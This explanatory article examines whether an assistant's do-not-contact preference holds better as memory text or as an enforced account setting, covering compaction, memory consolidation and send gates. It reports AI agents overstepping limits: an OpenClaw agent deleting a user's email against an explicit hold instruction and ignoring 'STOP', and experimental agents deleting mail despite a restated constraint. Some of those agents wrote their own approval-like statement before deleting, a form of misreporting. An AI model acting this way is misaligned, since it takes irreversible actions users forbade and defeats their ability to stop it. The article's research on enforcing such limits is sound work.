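# Storing a user's do-not-contact preference: assistant memory or account settings

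## Unsolicited messages from assistants and where a request to stop them can be kept

A proactive message is one an AI assistant sends without replying to something the user has just written, such as an eight o'clock morning reminder or an unprompted question about how yesterday's interview went. A few years ago, ordinary chat assistants could only reply to what the user typed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced that ChatGPT could now "start the conversation" with a daily batch of researched updates, and proactive messages have since become common. OpenAI now offers Plus subscribers worldwide dots, assistants that watch a person's connected apps and look for ways to help before anyone asks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots began texting some American subscribers unprompted in late October.

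A stop request is anything a user says or does to end some or all of an assistant's unsolicited messages. A do-not-contact preference is the stored form of that request, such as a line of text or a switch on a settings page. For example, a user tells an assistant, "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes," and the assistant agrees. Whether later messages follow the request depends on where the system stored it and what reads it before the next message goes out.

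### What makes an assistant write first

An assistant can send an unsolicited message on a schedule, in response to an event outside the conversation, or because the model decides a message is worth sending.

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes one-time and recurring tasks that run at set times. Users usually request these tasks, but connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update without a request. The help page includes an entry for people wondering why they received one.

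ChatGPT can respond to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, such as a new email or a message in a work channel, up to 30 times an hour across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. It also runs monitoring tasks, which check for changes and notify the user of relevant ones. A user could learn of a flight change through a task triggered by Gmail messages from the airline, or through a recurring check that looks up the flight.

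The model's own decision to send a message is the hardest of these to define. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, one part of the assistant watches the user's actions and notifications with read-only tools and ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. Commercial products do something similar on a larger scale. Anthropic's assistant Duet checks connected accounts every few hours and is supposed to write only when something needs attention, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. When Anthropic opened a waitlist for Duet, it was still testing the assistant's judgment about when to write.

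These causes overlap, because a model cannot decide anything until a clock or an event starts it running. It is more useful to distinguish messages by whether a rule had already determined that they would be sent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on this distinction, calling an intervention proactive only if the system introduces something the instruction did not already entail, could have stayed silent or done something else, chose based on beliefs about the user and the consequences, and aimed at a benefit the user would endorse or share in. A timer set by the user initiates a message but is not proactive under this definition, because a rule fixed its trigger in advance.

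That definition is too narrow for someone who wants quiet, because a digest from a timer they forgot about also interrupts them. But the distinction matters when turning messages off. Somebody can stop a scheduled message by deleting its schedule, but a check-in that the model thought of has no entry of its own in any list, so either the model has to hold back or some software has to block the message. In the 3 March example, "checking in" is probably the model's idea, and the flight notice would come from an event or a monitoring task.

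The model may not be free to stay silent. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) proposes a framework for assistants that plan messages over hours and days, with an optional limit on silence. Once the assistant has been quiet for longer than a configured time, its next valid decision must produce at least one visible message, and the model cannot choose silence again. Only external policy, which in Yang's framework includes user authorization, quiet hours and rate limits, overrides the limit. With the limit on, a user who had only persuaded the model to keep quiet would still hear from it.

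### One check-in, from trigger to phone

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its documentation page *Heartbeat* gives enough detail to trace a single message. The agent wakes every 30 minutes by default. Suppose it wakes at 2 p.m. on 4 March, the day after the request.

Before calling the model, ordinary software checks whether the time falls within the user's active hours, if any are set, and whether other work is already in the queue. It also skips the run if a small checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty. If the run goes ahead, the software then calls the model with a standing prompt to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention.

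The model now reads its input and drafts a message. The sample checklist in the documentation includes a light daytime check-in when nothing else is pending. Nothing is pending, so the model writes something like "Anything you need today?" A stop request in text form could prevent the message at this step if the text is in the model's context.

The user's request may not be in the model's context when a wake-up runs. One option, which OpenClaw recommends to cut costs, starts each wake-up in a fresh session with no earlier conversation. With that option on, a request made only in the 3 March chat can't affect the 4 March decision, so even a model that follows instructions perfectly could still send the check-in.

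The draft then goes back to ordinary software. If the model returned only the acknowledgement, or the acknowledgement with a short remark, the software drops the reply. Otherwise it treats the reply as an alert and looks up where to send it. No destination is set by default, so a new installation runs the model but sends nothing out. If the user has chosen the last-used channel, the message goes there unless another setting blocks direct messages or suppresses alerts on that account. The phone's operating system then controls whether the screen lights up.

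A stop request can therefore take effect before the model runs, while it drafts, or afterwards, with different results. Setting the wake-up interval to zero ends the check-ins, along with any flight watch that relied on the same wake-ups. Emptying the checklist file also prevents the run. A user could easily make the mistake of deleting the file instead, in which case OpenClaw still runs the model and leaves it to decide what to do.

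When an assistant drafts messages ahead of time, they have longer to become outdated before they are sent. In Yang's example, an assistant learns of a job interview, prepares a good-luck message for the next morning, and sends it even though the user has since said the interview is off. Similarly, a check-in that the assistant queued on 2 March could still be sent after the 3 March request. Yang proposes rechecking every planned message against the latest context before sending it, so that reaching the scheduled time is not enough to authorize delivery. The model judges content, relevance and tone, while fixed software controls timing and authorization. A software check that every outgoing message must pass before delivery is called a send gate.

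There is some evidence that models handle cancelled plans badly. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested eight models and pipelines on maintaining a user's timetable from ongoing chats. The systems frequently acted when they should not have and struggled with cancelled events. The chats were synthetic and the task was keeping a calendar, so the result doesn't measure whether models obey a request to stop. But it is evidence against assuming that a model will notice when a message is no longer needed.

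### Places to keep the request

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. It holds the recent conversation and any text the product's software adds, such as the developer's standing instructions or the contents of a file. An instruction in the window only makes some replies more likely than others, so the model may not follow it.

Compaction replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary when the context window fills. A model typically writes the summary, often without the user ever seeing it. The model can ignore an instruction in the summary as easily as one in the original, and the summary can also omit the instruction entirely.

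A memory entry is free text that the system keeps between conversations and shows to the model when the text seems relevant. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, that ChatGPT may also save details by itself, and that it selects which available information to use in a response. Entries can also change, because a background process described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* now synthesizes memory from many conversations and updates it over time. OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that memory should carry. This resembles a request to stop messages, but it governs what goes into a reply rather than whether a message is sent. A model with "no check-ins" in its memory can still write a check-in.

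OpenClaw's checklist file is text of the same kind. The user can edit it, and the agent can edit it on request. OpenClaw also suggests a standing line inviting the agent to replace the checklist whenever it becomes stale. With that line in place, a stop request in the file would last only until the model judged the checklist stale.

Custom instructions are text given to the model, which may not follow them, although they look like a setting because the user types them into a settings page. OpenAI describes them as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond, whereas memory develops across conversations. The user writes custom instructions, which is an advantage over memory.

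An account setting is a field with fixed possible values, stored outside the model and read by ordinary software. The user changes it on a settings page, or the assistant changes it through a tool if the product provides one. If the software checks the field before sending, the setting applies even when the model generates a message that violates it. The documentation for Iris, a small personal assistant, distinguishes guidance, which the model weighs, from boundaries, which are "hard constraints". One of its boundaries, Do Not Disturb, blocks every proactive message until the user turns it off. For the user in the example, it would block notice of a cancelled flight as well as the check-ins.

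Tang and colleagues explain the reason for such a separation. In their model, the system keeps a changing estimate of what the user wants and a separate ledger of which actions the user has permitted, for what purpose, and until when. The ledger is "not a model guess". Only a verified event such as consent or revocation can change it, while a general reaction, like ignoring a message, changes only the estimate. This prevents a model from inferring a permission that nobody gave. It also means that typing "stop checking in on me" into a chat changes no permission until software recognizes it as a revocation, so storing permissions outside the model works only as well as that recognition step.

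A device notification permission is the user's answer when a phone or browser asks whether an app may show alerts. The operating system or browser applies it, and the model cannot override it. However, it covers only one app on one device, and the message still arrives in the app and perhaps by email. Denying alerts to ChatGPT also doesn't stop texts from a ChatGPT dot, because they arrive through the phone's own messaging app. A user sets up texting by saving a contact card for the dot, as Diario TI's *Los dots de ChatGPT ya pueden escribir por iMessage y RCS* explains.

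The table shows how each half of the 3 March request could be recorded in assistant memory and in account settings. It lists possible settings, and few products are likely to have all of them.

| Place | "Stop checking in on me" | "Only write if my flight changes" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, or its summary | The user's words, or a paraphrase | The user's words, or a paraphrase |
| Memory entry or custom instructions | "Does not want check-ins" | "Wants to hear about flight changes only" |
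| Account setting | Check-ins: off | Flight alerts: on |
| List of scheduled and event-triggered tasks | No check-in task | A task that watches the flight |
| Device notification permission | Alerts off for the whole app | No way to express it |

The right-hand column is harder to fill because nearly every place can store a plain "no", but the exception needs either free text or a field designed for it. The refusal and the exception can also conflict if they are stored in different places. If a setting blocks all proactive messages while the flight exception is stored in memory, the model drafts the flight notice and the software discards it. If all proactive messages stay switched on and the request is stored only in memory, the flight notice gets through, but an unwanted check-in may too. An unwanted check-in is annoying, but a discarded flight notice could make someone miss a trip, so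 a system that can't store the refusal and the exception equally well has to choose which one to protect.

### Survival and obedience

A request to stop unsolicited messages works only if the system retains it and then obeys it. Retention means that the stored instruction is still present after compaction or another change to memory. Compliance means that the system acts as the instruction requires.

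Whether a do-not-contact request is retained and whether it is followed are largely separate questions. A memory entry can remain intact on the memory page while the model, started by a timer, writes a check-in anyway. An account setting can read "off" while a newer channel, such as texting, sends messages without checking it. Three months without a message are weaker evidence than they seem, because the assistant may have had no reason to write. If the request is stored as text in memory, both retention and compliance are uncertain each time the model runs. Compliance with an account setting depends on whether every channel checks it before sending, which an engineer can find out by reading the code.

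## How a stop request kept as memory text gets lost

A stop request stored as text can fail at several points before the next wake-up. Compaction can drop it from the summary. A later memory entry can overwrite or contradict it. The system can keep the entry but never show it to the model. The model can also read the request and send a check-in anyway.

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from other kinds of instruction, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm", so applying it to check-ins takes some inference. Researchers call these side constraints, meaning user instructions that limit how the assistant does a task without changing the goal. "Stop checking in on me" fits the definition because it rules out one way of doing the assistant's job without changing the job itself.

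### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the chat, which shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and had typed "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03, while it kept running commands to trash old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

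Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. The reports differ on whether the agent deleted the entire inbox, as Goldman wrote, or attempted to delete emails, according to the database entry.

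Compaction is a poor explanation for why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Her earlier instruction had gone missing, but her commands to stop were at most a few minutes old, so they had little time to disappear into a summary. The agent may not have read new messages while it was busy, or it may have read them and carried on.

### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation to count how often it goes wrong. The inbox held 460 emails, most of them from the Enron archive, totaling about 157,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, and could list, read and delete mail. The user asked for suggested deletions and told the agent not to act until told to, and that instruction was the only thing preventing it from deleting mail.

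Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using the same compaction prompt as OpenClaw. The agent then resumed from the summary after a message such as "Keep going." The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. After compaction it deleted email in 30 of the 100. The constraint survived in the summary in 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 where it had not. That gives two violation rates:

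- Constraint lost: 28 of 75 sessions, or 37%.
- Constraint kept: 2 of 25 sessions, or 8%.

In the other 47 sessions that lost the constraint, the agent still deleted nothing. Likewise, an assistant that has stopped checking in could already have lost the user's stop request but not yet sent another check-in.

The percentages are less certain than a sample of 100 sessions would suggest. The 25 sessions that kept the constraint came from only five summaries, so one unusual summary could change the 8% substantially. The zero before compaction comes from 20 separate runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The summaries that lost the constraint may also have differed in other ways. One of them changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email, which would itself encourage deletion.

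A second condition avoids part of this problem. It used the same summaries and mailbox but restated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since nothing else changed, the missing constraint probably accounts for more than half of the violations.

### What a summary keeps

To measure retention more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted them into long histories of ordinary chats, tool-using agent runs, and research runs. They compacted each history and used a model to check whether the constraint was still there as an instruction. Its labels matched a human reader's in all 50 cases they compared. On average, 17% of the constraints were still there as instructions after compaction.

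That average is the unweighted mean of widely varying results from 24 combinations of compaction method and history type. A quarter of the combinations use crude methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, that retained almost nothing. Among the rest, the average is about 9% for the open-weight language models and about 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer and longer histories.

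Retention reached about 90% on agent runs of 10,000 tokens and fell as the runs grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens in either case. At 100,000 tokens, the average summary was about 180 times shorter than the original, leaving little room for a sentence about check-ins alongside everything else.

A constraint's position in the history also affects whether it survives compaction. With OpenClaw's compaction prompt on agent runs, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. The researchers attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarize, which comes at the very end. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, retention from the first message rose to 59%, while retention from the last barely changed. People make a stop request once and expect it to hold, but a request made on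 3 March is far from the end of the history a few weeks later, and so more likely to be lost.

Users can make a stop request somewhat more likely to survive by changing its wording. On the same agent runs, a plainly stated constraint survived 24% of the time. Opening with "This is an important constraint" raised that to 38%, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%, so combining them added nothing. Repetition also helped in a separate test on chats, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and it had levelled off by about thirty.

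A better prompt for the summarizer doesn't solve the problem either. OpenClaw's prompt already has a heading for constraints and preferences, and with it gpt-oss-120b retained none of the 750 constraints inserted into chats. With a prompt from Anthropic and an added instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, retention on chats reached 38% at best. The chats are the closest match to a personal assistant's history, with an average of 257 user messages on shifting subjects. But they are somewhat artificial because the researchers built each one from many separate conversations, and a single user's history may be more coherent.

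The methods also did poorly on constraints that people had written for their own purposes, with none retaining more than 28.6% of the 126 taken from GitHub issues.

Two compaction methods would keep the words "stop checking in on me" in the history. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, describe one that selects old messages instead of rewriting them. It protects every user message, even when that exceeds the space budget. The summarizer they compare it with, modelled on OpenAI's Codex, also preserves past user instructions. Their tests measured coding performance, not whether a model would heed one old line among hundreds.

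Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, similarly infer that constraints disappear more because a model rewrites the text than because the text gets shorter. They base this on a study in which replacing old tool output with placeholders worked as well as summarizing it. Wang and colleagues' remedy fits this view, since it copies constraints into a separate list that the summarizer never touches, and it retained over 90% of them.

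### Compaction after compaction

An assistant used for months will compact its history many times, and each summary is used to write the next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". In Du's example, a day-one instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but tends to vanish by the third. That example is only an illustration, but Zahn and Chana (2026) measured a similar loss in *Facts as First-Class Objects*.

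In one experiment, an 88-turn conversation contained 20 project constraints, each stated once and in passing, the way people state decisions in real work. One was that the client had vetoed the Redis database after an incident. The conversation was summarized three times, with the second and third summaries each made from the previous summary plus new work. Averaged over five runs, 91% of the constraints were intact after the first summary, 62% after the second and 46% after the third.

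The simplest way to project such losses over months is to assume a fixed chance of survival per day. Suppose a stop request has a 98% chance of getting through each day. After *n* days the chance that it is still there is 0.98 to the power *n*:

- After 30 days: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55
- After 90 days: 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16

A system with a 2% chance of losing a stop request each day will probably lose it within five weeks, and about 16% of such requests will remain after 90 days. To keep 90% of them for 90 days, the system's daily chance of losing a request would have to be about 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 850.

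This arithmetic is useful for showing how demanding "it lasts" is as a requirement. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Zahn and Chana's results don't follow a constant rate. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the share that survived each round:

| Compactions so far | Constraints intact | Survived this round | Expected at a constant 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
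| 2 | 62% | 68% | 83% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% | 75% |

The first round lost 9% of the constraints, and the second lost almost a third of what was left. Extrapolating from a single compaction would have predicted that 75% would survive three rounds, but only 46% did. With 20 constraints and five runs, the difference between the second and third rounds is small enough to be noise, but the increase in losses after the first round is harder to dismiss. One possible reason is that the first summary can weaken a constraint without removing it. After round one, 9% of the constraints were only partly right and none had disappeared, but after round two 37% were gone.

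How often compaction happens also depends on how much someone uses the assistant. A talkative user might trigger several compactions in a day and a quiet one none for a month, so no single daily rate applies to everyone.

In Zahn and Chana's test, a model that lost a constraint carried on confidently and fell back on the usual choice. The test used constraints that differed from common defaults, such as seven retries where three is normal, so a model that lost that constraint went back to three. An assistant built to write first sends check-ins by default. If it loses a stop request, the check-ins are likely to resume, and the user gets no warning.

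In the same paper, Zahn and Chana compacted 2,000 pharmacology facts into a short summary and asked the model about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly, and for the other 60% it said it didn't have the information rather than inventing an answer. So a user who asks "What did I tell you about check-ins?" may get an honest "I don't know", but a scheduled wake-up doesn't normally begin with that question.

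### Later entries that replace or contradict the request

Many assistants also turn conversations into memory entries, which researchers call consolidation. Moving a stop request into memory protects it from compaction if the system writes the entry from the original conversation. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a system that extracts memories from a summary stores any paraphrasing error as fact.

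The first risk is that the system writes no entry at all. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from popular agent-memory systems, with seven language models each. When the user had stated something directly, the resulting memories contained it 61.5% of the time. With one minimal set of instructions, the rate rose from 58.0% to 98.2% when the researchers marked the passage as something to keep. The statements concerned airline, retail and telecom tasks, so the rates for stop requests won't be exactly the same. But the large increase suggests that a user who doesn't want to be contacted should say "remember this", and that a product should treat a stop request as if it included those words.

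Zhan and colleagues mainly study a different fault, which they call authority collapse. Consolidation keeps a claim but drops its source, so something that a third party or the assistant said appears to have come from the user. They wrote 350 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair contained the same claim, made by the user in one and by a source that couldn't speak for the user in the other. Authority collapse appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations of writing instructions and model. The exception stored none of the unauthorized claims, so it had none to mislabel. Across all combinations, the systems left out 74% of the unauthorized claims, but about two thirds of those they stored had lost their source.

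The danger for a do-not-contact preference is that memory may also falsely record that the user wants contact. Suppose the assistant once offered to send a morning check-in and the user never replied. Consolidation could record this as "User wants a morning check-in". One of the benchmark's seven categories covers this error, in which an assistant's suggestion becomes a user's decision. Memory would then hold both the false entry and the user's actual refusal, and the model couldn't tell from the text which one was real.

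The models in the study could not tell whether the user had authorized an action. When they received a claim without its source, they took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases, compared with 49.4% when the user had authorized it. Writing the source into the text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%, while a separate label with fixed values, such as "authorized" or "unendorsed", lowered it to 5.8%. In a full pipeline where a model assigned the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero.

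A stop request could lose authority in memory, for instance if "stop checking in on me" becomes "User sometimes finds check-ins annoying". Zhan and colleagues studied claims that gain authority, and the benchmark does not separately measure how often the reverse happens.

An entry that was true when saved can also cause trouble once it is out of date. Suppose the user said in January that they enjoyed a morning message, and the assistant saved that. If the system only ever adds entries, the January remark and the March refusal are both active, and both look relevant to a decision about checking in. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conflict in a simulated stream of changing preferences. After the preferences had fully reversed, an add-only memory led to the right choice 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for no memory at all.

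The simulation followed fixed rules and used no language model, so it shows how stale entries can cause harm but not how often they do so in real assistants. According to Zhou and colleagues, if the system shows the model an outdated entry with probability ξ, and the model follows it with probability η, the entry adds at least ξη to the error rate, compared with a memory that has retired it. If the January remark appeared in half of all wake-ups and the model acted on it in 40% of those, one wake-up in five would produce an unwanted message. At OpenClaw's default of one wake-up every half hour, that would be nine or ten a day.

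An obvious fix is to let the newest statement replace the old one. In the one test with a real language model and plainly stated facts, this raised accuracy to 89.0%, from 58.3% with add-only memory. It did badly in simulations where the system had to infer the change from results, because the old entry stayed in place until the system happened to find a new success. A spoken stop request is closer to the plainly stated case.

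Replacing older entries with newer ones leaves two difficulties. First, the system has to recognize that two entries concern the same thing, even when they share no words, as with "enjoys a morning message" and "stop checking in on me". Zhou and colleagues used a rule to match entries in their tests, and they acknowledge that matching is harder for open-ended memories. Second, replacement can erase the refusal. On 10 March the user thanks the assistant for a useful note about the flight, and the system saves "appreciates updates", which replaces the stop request because it is newer.

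TEPA, the mechanism Zhou and colleagues propose, is more cautious because it retires an old entry only when enough recent evidence contradicts it. One friendly remark therefore wouldn't cancel a well-established refusal, but a well-established "enjoys a morning message" could also outlast the first request to stop. In the simulations, TEPA's errors were concentrated in the first few trials after a reversal, while contradictory evidence was still building up. People who ask for messages to stop reasonably expect this to happen at once, so a refusal should probably need less evidence to take effect than to be cancelled.

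### Stored but not retrieved

A correct, current memory entry has no effect if the system doesn't select it for the model to read. A common method turns the current input into a search query and fetches the entries most similar to it. Du notes that the input is often a poor query. For example, answering "Why did that crash?" requires the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question.

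Proactive messages make this worse. When a user types something, the assistant can search memory using the user's words. A timer gives it only a standing prompt, such as OpenClaw's instruction to read a checklist, and nothing in that prompt resembles "no check-ins". A search based on that prompt alone could easily miss the entry. Searching again after drafting the message might work better, since "Anything you need today?" is recognizably a check-in.

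A stop request can also get lost among similar entries. Zahn and Chana built sets of nearly identical documents that differed only in a few details, such as the year and phase of a drug trial and the value it measured. Similarity search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On a less repetitive collection, it returned the right fact every time, even among 10,000. A user who refines their wishes over several months could create similarly repetitive entries, such as "no check-ins about work", "no check-ins at weekends" and "check-ins are fine before a flight". A search may return the third entry and miss the first two.

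### Retrieved but not followed

In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated the constraint. Compaction and retrieval can't explain those deletions, because the instruction was in the latest user message. In some sessions, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In others, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually removing eight messages. In multiple-choice tests on full histories that still contained the constraint, Wang and colleagues also found that the model picked the forbidden option roughly three to four times in ten.

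Crowding is one suspected reason a stop request gets lost. Du describes how a model's attention has to spread over everything in the context window, so each added piece of text makes it harder to focus on the rest. Loading every memory entry into every wake-up would prevent retrieval failures but worsen the crowding.

Competing instructions are another likely reason a stop request gets lost. On an OpenClaw installation with the sample checklist, the wake-up prompt instructs the model to follow the checklist strictly, and the checklist suggests a light daytime check-in. The model would have to give a memory entry saying "no check-ins" priority over both. In the inbox experiment, some restated constraints also competed with a summary that had already described the job as deleting mail.

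Zhan and colleagues' full pipeline gives a rough idea of how often things go wrong after storage. The system saved the user's statement in 256 of 350 histories and made the correct tool call in 140, or 55% of those it had saved. When the researchers gave the same model the memory directly, without a search, it succeeded 53% to 57% of the time, depending on how they labelled the entry. In this test, retrieval therefore caused few of the failures after storage, and most came from how the model used the text. A single wrong argument counted as a failure, and the tests required an action, whereas a stop request requires the assistant not to act. Holding back may be easier than getting every argument right, or harder for an assistant whose instructions encourage it to be helpful.

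### The case for text

Even so, memory text can record a request like "Stop checking in on me, except in the week before my exam, and even then not about my father," while a settings page can record only the distinctions its designers thought of. With text, the user also doesn't have to find the right page or know whether the product classifies an unwanted message as a "reminder" or a "suggestion".

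Memory text also works better than a settings switch when the company adds new features. If the company introduces wellness tips, a switch labelled "check-ins" may not cover them, but a model can infer from "only write if my flight changes" that the user doesn't want them.

Retention will probably also improve as models do. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-mini over larger models to save money, and even then the long-history experiment cost about $800. The model still kept far more constraints than the open-weight models did, but its retention depended heavily on the kind of history. With OpenClaw's compaction prompt, it retained 98% of constraints in research runs, its best result, and only 6.7% in chats. A research run contains only one or two user messages, so the constraint is easy to spot, while a chat contains hundreds.

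Other comparisons found equally uneven results across models. Zahn and Chana had four models summarize the same kind of facts. At twofold compression, Claude Opus retained 80% and GPT-5.4 retained none. At tenfold compression, Opus retained 15%. The test used one random seed and exact numerical facts, which are harder to summarize than a plain refusal. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the share of user statements that reached memory ranged from 36.5% with GPT-5.4 mini to 77.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 54.6% with the larger GPT-5.5.

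Much of this loss is avoidable, which is the best argument for storing the request as text. Models are good at finding a fact in their context window, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly with up to 7,000 facts there. A do-not-contact preference takes perhaps twenty tokens, so a product could insert it word for word into every run, including every wake-up, and avoid compaction, consolidation and search. The model would still have to obey it, and gpt-oss-120b deleted email against instructions in 13 of 100 sessions, even though the instruction was in its newest message.

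## How a setting outside the model blocks messages

An account setting can stop a check-in even when the model has lost or ignored the user's request, because ordinary software reads the setting after the model has finished writing. Companies that build agents already tell developers to use this kind of control for anything that must not happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instruction files named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. It can also run hooks, which are commands that the surrounding software starts at set points, such as just before the model uses a tool. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises against putting a "never do this" rule in the instruction file, because Claude follows such a rule most of the time but can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file that contains malicious instructions. A hook can still block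 the tool call in these cases, and compaction doesn't affect hooks because their configuration isn't part of the conversation.

Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files and Claude's saved notes as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the client software enforces permission settings regardless of what Claude decides. OpenClaw calls instructions in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and relies on tool policies, approvals and similar controls for hard enforcement. Moving a rule from an instruction file into a hook doesn't always remove the dependence on a model's judgment, because two of Claude Code's five hook types pass the decision to a model.

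In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a 2026 talk from IBM Research, Baracaldo observes that some policies can't be enforced deterministically, while others need guarantees that a probabilistic method can't provide. The request "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes" contains both kinds. Software can easily drop every unsolicited message that didn't come from the flight watch, but it can't easily determine whether a friendly sentence at the end of a flight notice counts as checking in.

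### Inside the send gate

In pseudocode, the send gate is a single function:

```
send(message):
    setting = read_setting(message.user)

    if message.trigger == "user_message":
        decision = "deliver"      # answers something the user wrote
    else if setting is unreadable:
        decision = "hold"         # try again later
    else if setting[message.trigger] == "on":
        decision = "deliver"
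    else:
        decision = "drop"         # switched off, or not listed

    log(message.id, message.trigger, decision)
    if decision == "deliver":
        deliver(message)
```

After the 3 March request, the user's record has `flight_change` on and `check_in` off. At 2 p.m. on 4 March, the scheduler starts a model run labelled `check_in`. The model writes "Anything you need today?" and passes it to `send`. Because `check_in` is off, the gate blocks the message and logs the block. An hour later, an email from the airline starts a run labelled `flight_change`, and the gate delivers the message from that run. The gate doesn't read the text of either message, so the model can't get a blocked message delivered by rewording it.

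This works only if the label comes from the code that started the run. If the model set the label, it could label a check-in as a flight change, by mistake or otherwise, and the gate would let the message through.

The labels also have to distinguish the messages the user wants from the ones they don't. One OpenClaw wake-up can scan an inbox, look up a flight and offer a check-in, and everything it produces has the same trigger. A copy of OpenClaw's documentation on Hugging Face includes a delivery rule that blocks every message triggered by a scheduled job, which would block a scheduled flight watch along with a scheduled check-in. To block check-ins but still deliver flight updates, a developer would have to run the flight watch as its own job with its own label.

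Nylas (2026), which provides mailboxes for AI agents, offers a commercial gate of this kind for email. Developers write outbound rules, and Nylas's servers check them before handing a message to the email provider. When a blocking rule matches, the agent gets a 403 error, nobody receives the message, and no copy goes into the sent folder. If the server can't read a list that the rule depends on, it also blocks the message but returns a 503 error, which means the agent can try again. The 403 error corresponds to "drop" in the pseudocode, and the 503 error to "hold".

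Nylas also records the recipients, matching rules and action taken for every evaluation, and marks any block caused by a failure. This log is useful because a user who receives no messages can't otherwise tell whether the assistant never tried to send any or tried repeatedly and was blocked.

### Three places to put the block

Software can block a message before the model runs, when the model tries to send, or when the message reaches the phone.

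| Where the block is | Does the model run? | The check-in | The flight notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | No | Never written | Never written, if the same wake-up watches the flight |
| Sending tool | Yes | Written, then dropped | Delivered, if it has its own label |
| Device notification permission | Yes | Arrives silently in the app | Also arrives silently |

Blocking at the scheduler is the most thorough method for the messages it covers, because the agent never drafts a message that could be sent another way. On OpenClaw, setting the wake-up interval to zero does this, but only for wake-ups. OpenClaw agents can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the original chat has ended, so a daily check-in that the agent had already set up would probably continue.

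OpenClaw also lets a user keep the wake-ups but stop delivery, by choosing no destination or blocking direct messages. The agent can then continue its background work, but the user pays for drafts that nobody receives. A wake-up that includes the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, so 48 a day use about 4.8 million. Starting each one in a fresh session cuts the daily total to between about 100,000 and 240,000.

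Blocking at the sending stage can also leave the rest of the system acting as if the message had been sent. When a user turns off only the delivery of alerts, OpenClaw can still run its periodic checks and record when it last ran each one. It could then count a flight check as done even though the user never heard the result. Claude Code avoids this by giving the model the reason for a refusal so that it can adjust. The model might stop trying, or it might look for another tool that can reach the user.

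The device's notification permission acts last, after the message is already in the app. That may be enough for someone who mainly objects to the buzzing, but someone who doesn't want to be asked about a job interview will still find the question the next time they open the app.

For the 3 March request, the sending tool is the best single place to block messages because it can let the flight notice through and block everything else. Deleting the check-in job as well would avoid writing drafts that would never be sent.

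### Android notification channels

Android phones have a setting that the user can change and the app can't change back. Since version 8.0, Android has required apps to assign every notification to a channel, which is a category with its own sound, vibration and visibility. Android Developers' *Create and manage notification channels* explains that the app creates the channel with an ID, a name and an importance level. After that, the user controls how notifications in the channel behave, and the app can change only the channel's name and description.

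Suppose an assistant's app creates one channel called "Flight changes" and another called "Check-ins". In the phone's settings, the user sets "Check-ins" to the lowest level, which makes no sound and keeps notifications out of the status bar and the pull-down shade. When the app next posts a check-in, Android applies the user's level.

If the app tries to create the "Check-ins" channel again with high importance, Android ignores the new level and returns no error. Android's own tests, in a copy of the source code hosted by the e Foundation, cover this case. The app can read the current setting, suggest turning the sound back on and open the right settings page, but the user has to make the change.

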